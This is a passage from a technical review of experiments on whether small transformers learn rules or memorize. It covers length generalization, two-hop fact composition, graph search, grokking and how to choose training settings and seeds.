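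The conjecture also predicts the effect of changing the format. The researchers rewrote parity with letters in front of the bits and a running parity in the scratchpad, which gave it a short program. After training on strings of up to 40 bits, the networks in all runs solved 50-bit strings perfectly. The task of finding the most frequent symbol already had a short program, and adding a scratchpad that needed a longer one made the networks worse at it.

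The prediction's weakest point is that nobody can routinely work out the shortest program for a task. An experimenter may fail to find a short program that exists, and can't be certain that the training data rule out every wrong one. Another objection, from *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, is that a short program shows what a network could compute, but large networks with random initial weights may not learn it easily. The prediction also depends on the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. They generalized better than the baselines on tasks such as copying, parity and addition, for which the researchers had written programs with loops.

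### Reading a length failure

Until the experimenter has ruled out simpler explanations, a failure on longer inputs doesn't show whether the model learned the rule. Most of the checks below need only new test strings or another training run.

1. Check the accuracy at every trained length separately, and train on a range of lengths. A network that is imperfect on 40-digit sums, or that has only ever seen one length, gives little information about 60-digit ones.
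2. Change the layout but keep the problem easy, by writing short sums with extra leading zeros, as Shintani did. For parity, add zeros to the front of a short string, which leaves the answer unchanged. If accuracy collapses, the network can't handle the longer layout. The training data should include some padded inputs, so that the leading zeros themselves are not new.
3. Change the position scheme. Random starting positions show whether untrained position vectors are to blame, and shared position numbers show whether the network was failing to find the matching digits. If shared numbers repair the failure, the network can learn the column steps but not the alignment.
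4. Repeat the run with at least ten seeds, and report all of them. Choose when to stop training without looking at the long inputs. If some runs succeed and others fail, the network can represent a solution that extends to longer inputs, but the training does not reliably lead to it.
5. Look at which digits are wrong. An answer that stops early or uses neighbouring digits suggests a position error, and errors that occur only after long chains of carries point to the carry. A slow decline may need no special explanation. If each digit is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, 98.9% of 10-digit sums will be entirely correct but only 90.4% of 100-digit ones.
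6. If the failure remains, compare the wrong answers with those of specific shortcuts, such as writing the carry as the hundreds digit. For parity, test long strings that contain few ones. A network that looks up the total will get them right, while one that relies on the fraction of ones will still fail.

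## Holding out combinations of facts in a graph

A network that has to add a digit it never added in training can sometimes estimate the result from neighbouring digits. Researchers can rule out such estimates by teaching a network arbitrary facts, such as the name of each resident's doctor in an invented town, where knowing Ada's doctor gives no hint of Ben's. They can then test whether the network combines two facts it learned separately.

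### Single facts and two-hop questions

The facts form a graph in which each point is an entity, such as a person, and each arrow is a fact, labeled with a relation such as "doctor" or "landlord". For example, a "doctor" arrow from Ada to Ben means that Ada's doctor is Ben. Researchers usually give every entity and every relation its own token, so the network reads "Ada doctor" and has to predict "Ben". If Ben's landlord is Carla, a two-hop question reads "Ada doctor landlord", and the network has to answer "Carla" without first writing "Ben". Ben is called the bridge entity because the two facts share him.

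A network could answer a two-hop question by looking up the first fact and using the result to look up the second, or it could memorize the answer to every two-hop question in its training data. Withholding random two-hop questions detects pure memorization, but both facts in a withheld question will usually still occur in other two-hop training questions. A stricter split sorts the single facts into two groups, ID and OOD, before the program builds any questions. The network trains on all the single facts, but the two-hop training examples use only the ID facts, which are the larger group. When a test question joins two OOD facts, the network has learned both facts but has never had to combine either with another.

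### Two copies of every fact

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for these experiments in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on a random graph with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 outgoing edges, and each edge was one fact, for a total of 40,000 facts. Of these, 5% were out-of-distribution (OOD).

In the main run, the training data had 7.2 two-hop examples for every ID fact, or about 274,000 in total. The network got more than 99% of the training examples right after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on unseen questions made from ID facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then. It approached perfect accuracy on these only after about 50 times as many steps, a delay known as grokking. It was still failing on questions made from two OOD facts after 2 million steps.

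The ratio of two-hop examples to single facts largely determined how long the delay lasted. With 18 two-hop examples per ID fact, the network solved 96.7% of the unseen ID questions before it had fully fitted the training data. Changing the number of entities at a fixed ratio made little difference. However, each ID fact can start only about 19 questions whose second fact is also ID, so the training set with a ratio of 18 contained about 95% of them and left few for testing.

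Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by how much the network has to store. In the main run, memorizing everything means storing 40,000 single facts and 274,000 two-hop answers. Looking up one fact after the other requires storing the 40,000 facts plus a second copy of the 38,000 ID facts, or 78,000. Over long training, the network tends to end up with the solution that stores less, especially with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Adding two-hop examples increases the storage needed for memorization but hardly affects the two-step lookup. In line with this explanation, stronger weight decay shortened the delay.

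The second lookup needs its own copy of the fact because it happens in later layers than the first. The researchers traced this order by replacing internal activations with those from a different question and checking whether the answer changed. In the example above, the lower layers would look up Ada's doctor and hold "Ben" at the position of the word "doctor". The upper layers would then use "Ben" and "landlord" to find Carla. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact that only the lower layers store. No training example uses an OOD fact in the second step, so training doesn't lead the network to store it in the upper layers. On OOD questions, the middle of the network did hold the right bridge entity and the right second relation, so the failure is in the second lookup.

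Two further experiments support this account. In the first, the network had to compare two entities, for example to decide which of two people is older, and it also succeeded on OOD facts. It looks up both ages in parallel in the same lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. In the second, the upper four layers shared their weights with the lower four. The network then began to solve two-hop questions with OOD facts, though much later than those with ID facts.

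### An OOD fact in first or second place

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested questions in which only one of the facts was OOD. Their network, trained from scratch, first learned to answer unseen questions made from ID facts. Much later it also solved questions that began with an OOD fact and ended with an ID fact. It never solved questions that ended with an OOD fact.

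They then removed the training questions that used certain ID facts as the second fact, but kept those facts on their own and as the first fact in other questions. The network failed on questions that needed these facts second and did as well as before on the others. The more often a fact came second in training questions, the earlier the network solved unseen questions that ended with it.

OOD facts can transfer to the first position in a two-hop question because this kind of transformer reads from left to right. When it reaches "doctor" in "Ada doctor landlord", it has read the same text as in the single fact "Ada doctor", so its internal state is the same. Learning the single fact therefore trains the state that the two-hop question needs. Ye and colleagues call the success on OOD first facts illusory, because the network "cheats" by reusing representations that the ID facts shaped. This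 seems too harsh, since any procedure for the task has to reuse stored facts and the network answered correctly with facts it had never combined. But the transfer is fragile, since it disappeared when the researchers removed the ID facts in their single form and did not occur when half or more of the facts were OOD.

### Teaching the network that Ben is Ben

Several researchers have tried to repair the failure by changing only the training data. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) point out that single facts never require the network to connect "Ben" as an answer with "Ben" as an input. They therefore added training examples, called identity bridges, in which the network reads "Ben" and must output "Ben". The training data contained no two-hop questions.

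With identity bridges, transformers answered two-hop questions almost perfectly when the graph had one relation for the first step. Accuracy fell as the researchers raised the number of first-step relations to nine, both in GPT-2 and in three newer transformer designs. Without identity bridges, the networks failed even in the simplest case. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setup, its model can't answer two-hop questions unless the training data include identity bridges.

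Success in the simplest case does not require a two-step lookup. Lin and colleagues got similar results from a one-layer model that only adds up a contribution from each token in the question. This model had learned to associate Ada directly with Carla, which is enough if Ada leads to only one final answer but leaves nine candidates when there are nine relations. They conclude that standard transformers also tend to use this shortcut on these questions. When the researchers started from smaller random weights or used stronger weight decay, accuracy on the harder graphs largely recovered. The network's internal state after "Ada doctor" also became more similar to its state after "Ben", as a two-step lookup would require.

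### A placeholder in front of each fact

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the two-hop examples with ID facts and looked for a way to get OOD facts into the upper layers. Their network was the same size as Wang and colleagues', but their graph was smaller, with 200 entities and 20 relations. Every entity had one arrow for each relation, which gave 4,000 facts, 200 of them (5%) OOD. The network trained on about 47,900 two-hop questions, or 12.6 per ID fact.

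The table shows roughly how this graph's 80,000 possible questions divide into groups, and how earlier networks handled each group after ordinary training.

| First fact | Second fact | Questions | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | ID | 72,200 | Solved after long training |
| OOD | ID | 3,800 | Solved later still, if most facts were ID |
| ID | OOD | 3,800 | Not solved |
| OOD | OOD | 200 | Not solved |

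Venuto and Venuto test the last group. Their small test set can distinguish near-zero from near-perfect accuracy, but each question changes accuracy by half a percentage point.

Their change shifts the positions of the tokens. In the single fact "Ben landlord", "Ben" comes first and "landlord" second. In "Ada doctor landlord", "landlord" comes third, and the network holds "Ben" at the second position. For every single fact, ID and OOD, the researchers added a copy with a meaningless placeholder token in front. This puts "Ben" at the second position and "landlord" at the third, where the upper layers read them in a two-hop question. The copies add no new information, and no OOD fact occurs in a two-hop training example.

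With these copies, accuracy on the OOD questions rose late in training and became perfect. Without them it stayed near zero. Three further runs each removed one part of the training data:

- **Placeholder copies of the OOD facts only.** The network did not learn to answer OOD questions, so showing these facts in the right position was not enough.
- **Placeholder copies of all the ID facts and some of the OOD facts.** The network solved only part of the OOD questions.
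- **No two-hop examples.** The network failed on both ID and OOD questions, although it had every fact in both formats.

They also tried identity bridges in this graph, again without two-hop examples. The network fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored zero on both kinds of two-hop question. Their graph has 20 relations at both steps, while the hardest graphs of Lin and colleagues have nine at the first step and one at the second. The result is consistent with the decline that Lin and colleagues saw, but Venuto and Venuto describe their experiment as an adaptation rather than an exact replication.

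On a larger graph, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on OOD questions rose more slowly and was still not perfect when training ended. The researchers expect that it would become perfect with longer training, but they lacked the computing power to check. When only some of the OOD facts had placeholder copies, the network trained on this graph did not generalize to OOD questions at all.

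### Did the placeholder teach a rule?

Without the placeholder copies, the network never had to use an OOD fact in its upper layers, much as Hu and colleagues' large base-9 network never had to add 4 and 4 in the leading column. Both networks had learned a fact in one place but could not use it in another. The placeholder copies remove this obstacle, so the test now holds out only the combinations of facts, whereas before it also held out a sub-step.

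The network's success on those combinations is still generalization, because it had to learn the two-step procedure from questions about ID facts and apply it to facts it had never combined. The run without two-hop examples shows that the copies alone do not teach this procedure. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ID facts link the two formats, because those facts appear both in two-hop questions and behind the placeholder.

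But the network does not seem to have learned the more general rule that any known fact can serve in second place. The best evidence is the run with copies of only some OOD facts. All 3,800 ID facts occurred both with and without a placeholder in that run, so the network had plenty of evidence that the placeholder never changes the answer. If it had learned this, it should have been able to use the remaining OOD facts too. The partial score suggests that each fact needs its own copy. An experimenter could check this by comparing scores on questions whose second fact had a copy with scores on questions whose second fact did not.

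The method still takes fewer examples than training on the missing combinations, since it adds 4,000 and this graph has 7,800 two-hop questions that contain an OOD fact. Longer chains would probably need more formats, because Ye and colleagues found that in three-hop questions, too, only the first fact could be OOD. Longer chains are also harder to learn in general. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. Starting with easier questions reduced the need for extra data but did not remove it.

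### Choosing the right arm of a star

A two-hop question names the relations to follow, but in a path-finding task the network gets only a start and a goal and has to work out which arrows to follow. The arrows are part of the input and differ from example to example, so the network doesn't have to store any facts.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used star graphs, in which several arms of equal length lead away from a central point. For example, given the arrows 9→6, 3→5, 3→9 and 5→1, the start 3 and the goal 6, the correct output is 3, 9, 6. They drew the labels at random from 100 numbers and shuffled the arrows. For each graph shape, they trained on 200,000 examples and tested in-distribution, on new graphs of the same shape.

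The networks fitted the training data perfectly but chose the right arm of a new graph no more often than by guessing, about half the time with two arms and about a tenth of the time with ten. This was true of a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Comparing accuracy with one divided by the number of arms avoids mistaking 50% on two-armed stars for partial success. A lookup table would not help on new graphs either, because a star with two arms and nine points has about 7 × 10¹⁷ possible labellings.

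Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to how the networks are trained. At every position in training, a network receives the correct path so far. After 3, 9 it only has to find the arrow that leaves 9, which requires no planning. Only the first step away from the centre depends on the goal. Once the network has learned the easy steps, training on them no longer helps it learn how to find the goal. To check that the networks relied on this shortcut, the researchers gave them a random first step. In almost all settings, the networks then followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

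Reversing the output largely removed the problem, as it did for addition. A network that starts at the goal and works back to the centre has only one arrow to follow at each step, and even networks trained from scratch learned the task this way. Training a network to predict the whole path without seeing the earlier steps also worked on some of the easier graphs.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two million graphs, ten times as many, and eleven runs for each setting. The stars had two to five arms, and no run succeeded. Runs in which the network had to output only the first step failed too, so the easy later steps were not directly getting in the way. The layout of the input made a large difference, though:

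| Arrows | Position of start and goal | Two arms | Three arms | Four arms | Five arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | After the graph | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Shuffled | Before the graph | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Each arm kept together and in order | After the graph | 11 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Each arm kept together and in order | Before the graph | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

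Next-token prediction itself therefore does not prevent a network from choosing the right arm. However, keeping each arm together in the list makes the task much easier, because a network can find the goal and go back to the beginning of the same block without connecting the arrows one by one.

### Training a network to search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) tested whether a better mix of graphs would help. The graphs could have any shape without loops and up to 41 points, and the network had to output only the next point on a path to the goal. The paper measured difficulty by the lookahead, the number of steps the network has to search before it can tell which first step is right. If all the wrong branches end after two steps, the lookahead is 2, even if the goal is much farther away. With 41 points, the maximum lookahead is 20, which occurs when two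 branches of 20 points each leave the start.

They trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on 883 million examples, drawing new graphs throughout training, and compared three ways of generating them. When the program places arrows at random, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and higher values are exponentially rarer. A network trained on such graphs did poorly even at a lookahead of 5, although its training data included examples of it. A network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on harder graphs but worse on random ones. The third training set was balanced so that every lookahead was equally common, and the researchers designed its graphs so that simple shortcuts would not work. A network trained on this set was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

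That network also solved star graphs with shuffled arrows, on which all of Frydenlund's left-to-right networks in the table above had failed. It was trained on about 440 times as many examples and on more varied graphs, and it was not restricted to reading from left to right. The comparison does not show which of these differences mattered. In Frydenlund's experiments, a network that read the graph in both directions but wrote the path from left to right still failed with shuffled arrows, while one with no left-to-right part solved the task consistently in some settings.

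When Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer network on balanced graphs with a lookahead of at most 12, it could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing higher. The limit came from the training data, since a network of the same depth trained on the full range could handle a lookahead of 20.

An analysis of the trained network suggested that it searches from all points at once. For each point it keeps a set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If one layer's sets show that 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for 1. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer.

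Larger graphs were harder to learn, and larger networks did not solve the problem. Saparov and colleagues also let the network write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another. This made the task easier because the network could recover from a wrong first step, but it still struggled as the graphs grew. They conclude that standard training will not give future transformers a robust ability to search, which fits the trend they measured but is a strong claim to base on small networks.

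Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give a more optimistic mathematical result in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. They prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search on graphs with *N* points, and that the numbers its attention layers pass along need only about *N* log *N* bits. A single layer would need on the order of *N*² bits for graphs with many arrows. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, their construction can also look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead before choosing a branch, which is 2 steps for three layers and 9 for six. This shows that six layers can look at least 9 steps ahead, which is consistent with the lookahead of 20 that Saparov and colleagues reached with six layers.

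Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search through training and apply it to unseen graphs. The proof assumes an idealized form of training and a carefully chosen set of examples in which no label plays a special role, so it does not explain why ordinary training fails on larger graphs. Training ordinary transformers on the same kind of examples, at the sizes where Saparov's networks struggled, would help show whether the obstacle is the data or the training procedure.

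## Choosing dataset size, model size, training time and seeds

A single training run can lead to the wrong conclusion even when the data are suitable and the right problems are withheld. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on 80 of the 100 sums modulo 10, varying the random seed and the strength of weight decay. A run counted as a success if accuracy on the withheld sums reached 70% at any point. The success rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. Someone who had tried only a weight decay of 1.0 would have concluded that the network can't learn the task.

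Ootani's network had briefly trained on ordinary text, so it was not quite from scratch, although it still performed at chance on every standard benchmark. The 70% threshold is also low, because a lookup table that treats *a*+*b* and *b*+*a* as the same problem would solve about 73% of the withheld sums if the split ignores operand order. The pattern was similar with an 80% threshold, so weight decay clearly changed the outcome, but some of the successes may not reflect rule learning.

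### Generalization long after a perfect fit

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the delay that makes training length so important in *Grokking*. They trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each element had its own token, and the training set was a random share of each table.

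The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97, or about 4,700 equations. The network fitted these almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. An experimenter who stopped at 50,000 steps, fifty times as long as the network needed to fit the training set, would have seen only memorization.

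The delay between fitting the training set and generalizing depends heavily on the share of the table used for training. The table for combining rearrangements of five objects has 14,400 entries. When the training share was between 25% and 30%, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by five to eight. The time to fit the training set hardly changed. With much larger shares, training and held-out accuracy rose nearly together, so a long delay is typical only near the smallest training set that still leads to generalization.

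The networks did not generalize on some operations. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they failed to generalize within 100,000 steps even with 95% of the table in the training set. This doesn't show that the operation is unlearnable, since generalization on division came late in training.

### Why the delay occurs

The first explanations focused on weight decay, which more than halved the amount of data that Power's networks needed compared with most other changes to training. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. Once a network has fitted its training set, the loss is close to zero and barely changes the weights, so weight decay has the larger effect. If storing every answer takes larger weights than applying a rule, weight decay favours the rule, as in the explanation of the two-hop experiments.

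*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) adds the size of the initial weights as a factor in the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. It measures size by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Training loss is low at any norm above a value *w*_c, but test loss is low only in a band around *w*_c. A network that starts with a larger norm *w*₀ can therefore fit the training data while its norm is still far above the band. If only weight decay then moves the weights, the norm falls as *w*₀e^(−γ*t*), where γ is the strength of the decay. It reaches *w*_c after ln(*w*₀/*w*_c)/γ, so halving the weight decay should double the delay.

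Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to imitate another network. With initial weights twice the standard size, it never generalized without weight decay, generalized late with a little, and generalized sooner with more. With initial weights half the standard size, it generalized quickly in every case. They also produced the delay in a network that classified handwritten digits by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the initial weights. On an arithmetic task, they almost removed the delay by holding the weight norm at a small value. Networks trained on arithmetic usually show the delay even with standard initial weights because, on this account, the norm grows a lot while the network memorizes.

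*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this in which the delay is proportional to ln(*R*)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and *R* is the squared norm after memorization divided by the squared norm after generalization. In 293 runs, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to both learning rate and weight decay. Predictions made at memorization were off by 35% on average, which is accurate enough for planning training time.

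### What later work changed

Weight decay can't fully explain late generalization, because Power and colleagues turned it off in their best-known run to make the delay more striking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which late generalization also occurs without weight decay. In that model, regularization affects how long the delay lasts and whether the network can reach a given test accuracy.

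Researchers also disagree about whether the norm causes the delay in generalization or is only a symptom of it. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that it is a cause but describes several results that suggest otherwise. In one, networks trained on images and film reviews without weight decay generalized late, while their norm was rising. In another, a sparse part of a network generalized sooner than a full network with the same norm. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which penalties that favour sparse or simpler weight matrices also produced the delay.

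*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) proposes that the real cause is the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Shrinking the weights or raising the learning rate increases it. When the researchers kept the weight norm fixed by repeatedly rescaling the weights, networks generalized quickly for every seed. Networks whose norm could vary needed strong weight decay to do the same.

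These explanations all imply that experimenters should vary learning rate and weight decay together, because a good value of one depends on the other. The best values also differ between networks. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried 384 combinations of settings on simple networks without attention. At a weight decay of 1 or more, nearly all the networks generalized, while at 0.1 fewer than 60% did. But for Ootani's tiny transformer, 0.1 was the best value and 1.0 prevented learning.

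### How much data is fastest

Kataria also fitted a formula to the 297 runs that generalized. Doubling the share of the table used for training cut the time to generalization by about three quarters, while doubling the width of the network cut it by only about a sixth. The formula probably understates the effect of data near the smallest workable training set. It predicts that going from 25% to 30% of the table would make generalization about 1.5 times faster, while Power's result for a different operation implies five to eight times faster. Kataria's smallest share was 30%, and the fit leaves out the runs that never generalized.

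Ootani's results show that the range of dataset sizes between failure and success can be narrow. The task was (*a*·*b* + *c*·*d*) modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs. With about 800 training examples, none of ten runs succeeded. With 2,000 examples, four succeeded, and with 3,000, all ten did.

More data does not always speed up generalization, however. Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, trained transformers from scratch to carry out a method for comparing DNA sequences. The network receives two strings of five letters and has to write a 6 × 6 table of scores, in which most entries depend on three neighbouring entries. An answer counts only if all 36 entries are right. The training sets ranged from 200 to 100,000 of the million or so possible inputs. As the training set grew, the number of updates needed to reach 98% accuracy on new inputs first fell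 and then rose, so an intermediate size was fastest. In three-digit multiplication, by contrast, the number of updates fell and then levelled off.

The slowdown was in computing time, not final accuracy. Each update used 160 examples regardless of training set size, so the full budget of 50,000 updates was 80 passes through 100,000 examples but 1,600 passes through 5,000. Larger training sets needed fewer passes.

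So and colleagues looked for the cause in cellular automata, the task that Gray also used. In one rule, a cell's next value is the XOR of its left and right neighbours. Neither neighbour alone predicts the answer in a large random sample, but chance imbalances in a small sample let one neighbour predict it slightly better than guessing. This weak correlation may help the network start learning, and it disappears as the sample grows. To test the idea, they trained on rows in which 13 to 15 of the 20 cells were 1, to create such imbalances deliberately. With large training sets, the networks then learned to solve ordinary random rows in far fewer updates. The biased rows also differ from random ones in other ways, so the test does not isolate this cause, but the result is consistent with Charton and Kempe's finding that repeating a small set of examples can help.

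Around the dataset size at which the networks began to generalize, adding examples also made them fit the training set sooner, even though there was more to fit. A partly learned rule already explains many of the examples, so fewer need to be memorized. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports a similar effect in networks with large initial weights. As the training data grew, fitting first slowed down, because there was more to memorize, and then sped up.

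The averages in So and colleagues' main results exclude runs that never reached the threshold. At a size where only one of five runs succeeds, the average is just that run's result. The averages may therefore understate how long training takes to reach the threshold on the smallest training sets, and also on the largest if some runs ran out of time.

### Whether smaller networks generalize better

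In *Too Big to Think*, Joshua Barron and Devin White conclude that small networks learn rules because they lack the capacity to memorize. They trained transformers of four sizes on single-digit additions and subtractions, leaving out 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5. The smallest network, with 1,460 parameters, solved all four withheld problems in all ten attempts at each. Networks with about 5,300, 20,000 and 10.6 million parameters solved none. When the task was to memorize 50 capital cities, the smallest network got 8% right and the others got all of them.

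This is weak evidence for a general law:

- The 40 attempts cover only four problems, all with the same two digits, and the paper reports no repeated seeds.
- The researchers used the training data for validation as well, and reported each network's best score among the evaluations they made every 250 steps. The smallest network reached 100% at several points in training, so its success was not necessarily stable.
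- Training included 5+6, 5+8, 4+7 and 6+7, so a network could have estimated 5+7 from its neighbours. The smallest network's almost complete failure on numbers up to 19 fits this explanation.

To check for grokking, Barron and White also trained the largest network for 1.5 million steps, and it still failed. But they used a learning rate of at most 10⁻⁶ and a weight decay of 0.1, so weight decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 14% over the whole run. The formula of Truong and colleagues gives a delay before grokking on the order of ten million steps or more, so the run was probably too short to detect it.

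In other experiments, larger networks did slightly better or showed no clear trend. Kataria's wider networks generalized a little sooner, and GPT-2-medium filled in the larger held-out squares better than GPT-2. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) reports that doubling the layers from 12 to 24 in models trained from scratch did not improve accuracy on multi-step arithmetic. With pretrained GPT-2 models, results improved from the smallest size to the next but not beyond it.

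Whether larger models do better or worse may depend on how varied the training data is. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) found that GPT-2-sized networks needed more varied data than small ones and gave less stable results. On artificial knowledge graphs, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) identifies an optimal model size that grows with the number of training facts and shrinks, up to a point, with longer training. A trend across model sizes could therefore reverse when the dataset size or training time changes.

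### When memorization comes second

In grokking, models memorize before they generalize, but with other data the order can be reversed. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence had one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from category U at the beginning or the end. The training data contained 50,000 of the 100,000 possible A-to-E sequences.

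The researchers measured how many bits a network needs to encode a sentence, which is the sum of its per-word losses in base 2. A network that gives every word equal probability needs 6 log₂ 60, or 35.4 bits. One that has learned the grammar, but not which sequences occurred in training, needs log₂(2 × 10⁶), or 20.9 bits. If a network needs fewer than 20.9 bits for its training sentences, it must have memorized something about them.

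Early in training, all three sizes of network improved equally on training and unseen sentences as they learned the categories. The smallest network then stayed close to 20.9 bits on both. The two larger networks later fell below 20.9 bits on the training sentences and got worse on the unseen ones. This effect was strongest in the largest network, and all three seeds showed the same pattern. In a second language, made of word pairs from matching categories, the largest network predicted the right category for unseen pairs very early, then became less accurate as training continued for up to 500,000 steps.

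The difference from grokking probably comes from what the training loss rewards. In modular addition, the rule predicts every training answer with certainty, so a network that has learned it can't lower its loss by also storing the answers. In the artificial language, the grammar doesn't determine which sequences the experimenter included. A network that memorized all one million training sentences could reach a loss of log₂ 10⁶, or 19.9 bits per sentence, one bit lower than the grammar alone allows. These networks also trained without weight decay, so nothing penalized the extra storage.

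Late memorization also occurs outside artificial languages. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes "anti-grokking", in which a network generalizes and then loses test accuracy as training continues. Testing only at the end of a run can therefore miss a period when the network generalized.

### Running and reporting the experiment

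Before the first run, the experimenter should split the withheld problems into a validation set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop, and a test set used only for the final score. They should also define success in advance, for example as 95% of test problems right, and check that none of the rival procedures on the list can reach that score.

The training budget has to reflect settings such as the learning rate and weight decay. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, *R* ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the estimated delay, ln(*R*)/(ηλ), is then about 2,000 to 3,400 steps. With a weight decay of 0.01, it is 200,000 to 340,000. These are only starting points, because the true delay can differ by a constant factor and is much longer close to the smallest workable training set. Power and colleagues used a budget of 500,000 steps to measure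 generalization times there. For a network that trains in minutes, a sensible minimum is 100 times the number of steps it took to fit the training set, extended to 1,000 times before reporting a failure. Saving the network at logarithmically spaced steps, such as 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, records both late generalization and later decline.

The fraction of the data used for training is the first setting to vary, since it usually has the largest effect. Three or four values of weight decay, including zero, and three learning rates should come next, in every combination. Two or three network sizes and a smaller scale of initial weights can follow at the settings that look most promising. One run per combination is enough to find where networks generalize, but reporting a result there requires more runs.

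The number of seeds needed depends on how rare success is. The table gives the probability that every run fails in a setting that sometimes works.

| Share of runs that would succeed | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 27%, as in Ootani's runs at weight decay 0.01 | 73% | 39% | 4% | Below 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

Ten seeds per setting are a reasonable minimum, as in the length tests, but thirty are better where some runs succeed and others fail. With ten seeds, Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points in success rate as noise.

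Rerunning the same seed does not always reproduce a result either. Ootani trained 300 seeds twice, once with one processor thread and once with four, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore the rounding. The outcome changed for 49 seeds, but the number of successes was similar (74 and 81). In an early comparison, using a graphics processor seemed to suppress generalization, with a success rate of 45% against 95%, but across 100 matched seeds the rates were 85% and 86%. Experimenters should therefore keep the hardware and thread count fixed, report both, and compare settings on the same seeds.

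The share of successful runs should appear next to any average. If five runs reach 100% and five stay at 10%, the mean is 55%, a score no run had. Similarly, Gray's average of 10.6% on the XOR task does not show that eight of the 80 runs succeeded. For time to generalization, the median over all runs, with each failure counted as longer than the training budget, is safer than the mean over successful runs. If more than half of the runs fail, all that can be reported is that the median exceeds the budget.

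Experimenters should also say how many runs they discarded and why. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) repeats its analysis on 30, 24 and 16 runs for three tasks. For the first two tasks, it includes only runs that met preset criteria. This is reasonable for studying how grokking unfolds, but a success rate calculated from such runs would be too high. When transformers fail to learn a rule, experimenters should report the number of runs, the settings tried and the training length, as in "None of ten runs generalized at any of twelve settings within 500,000 steps."

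## Checking what the trained network computes

A held-out set can't distinguish procedures that give the same answer to every problem in it. Even two networks that solve all 3,481 sums modulo 59 may work in different ways. To tell them apart, researchers examine their activations, the values a network calculates between input and output. They look for a circuit, the part of the network that carries out the computation, then remove or change parts of the network and check whether it behaves as they would expect from that circuit.

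### Adding numbers as angles

The best-studied circuit does modular addition by treating numbers as positions on a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113. It fitted these quickly and generalized to the other pairs after around 10,000 epochs. The researchers then worked out its procedure from the weights:

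1. The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* gets the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus, and the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
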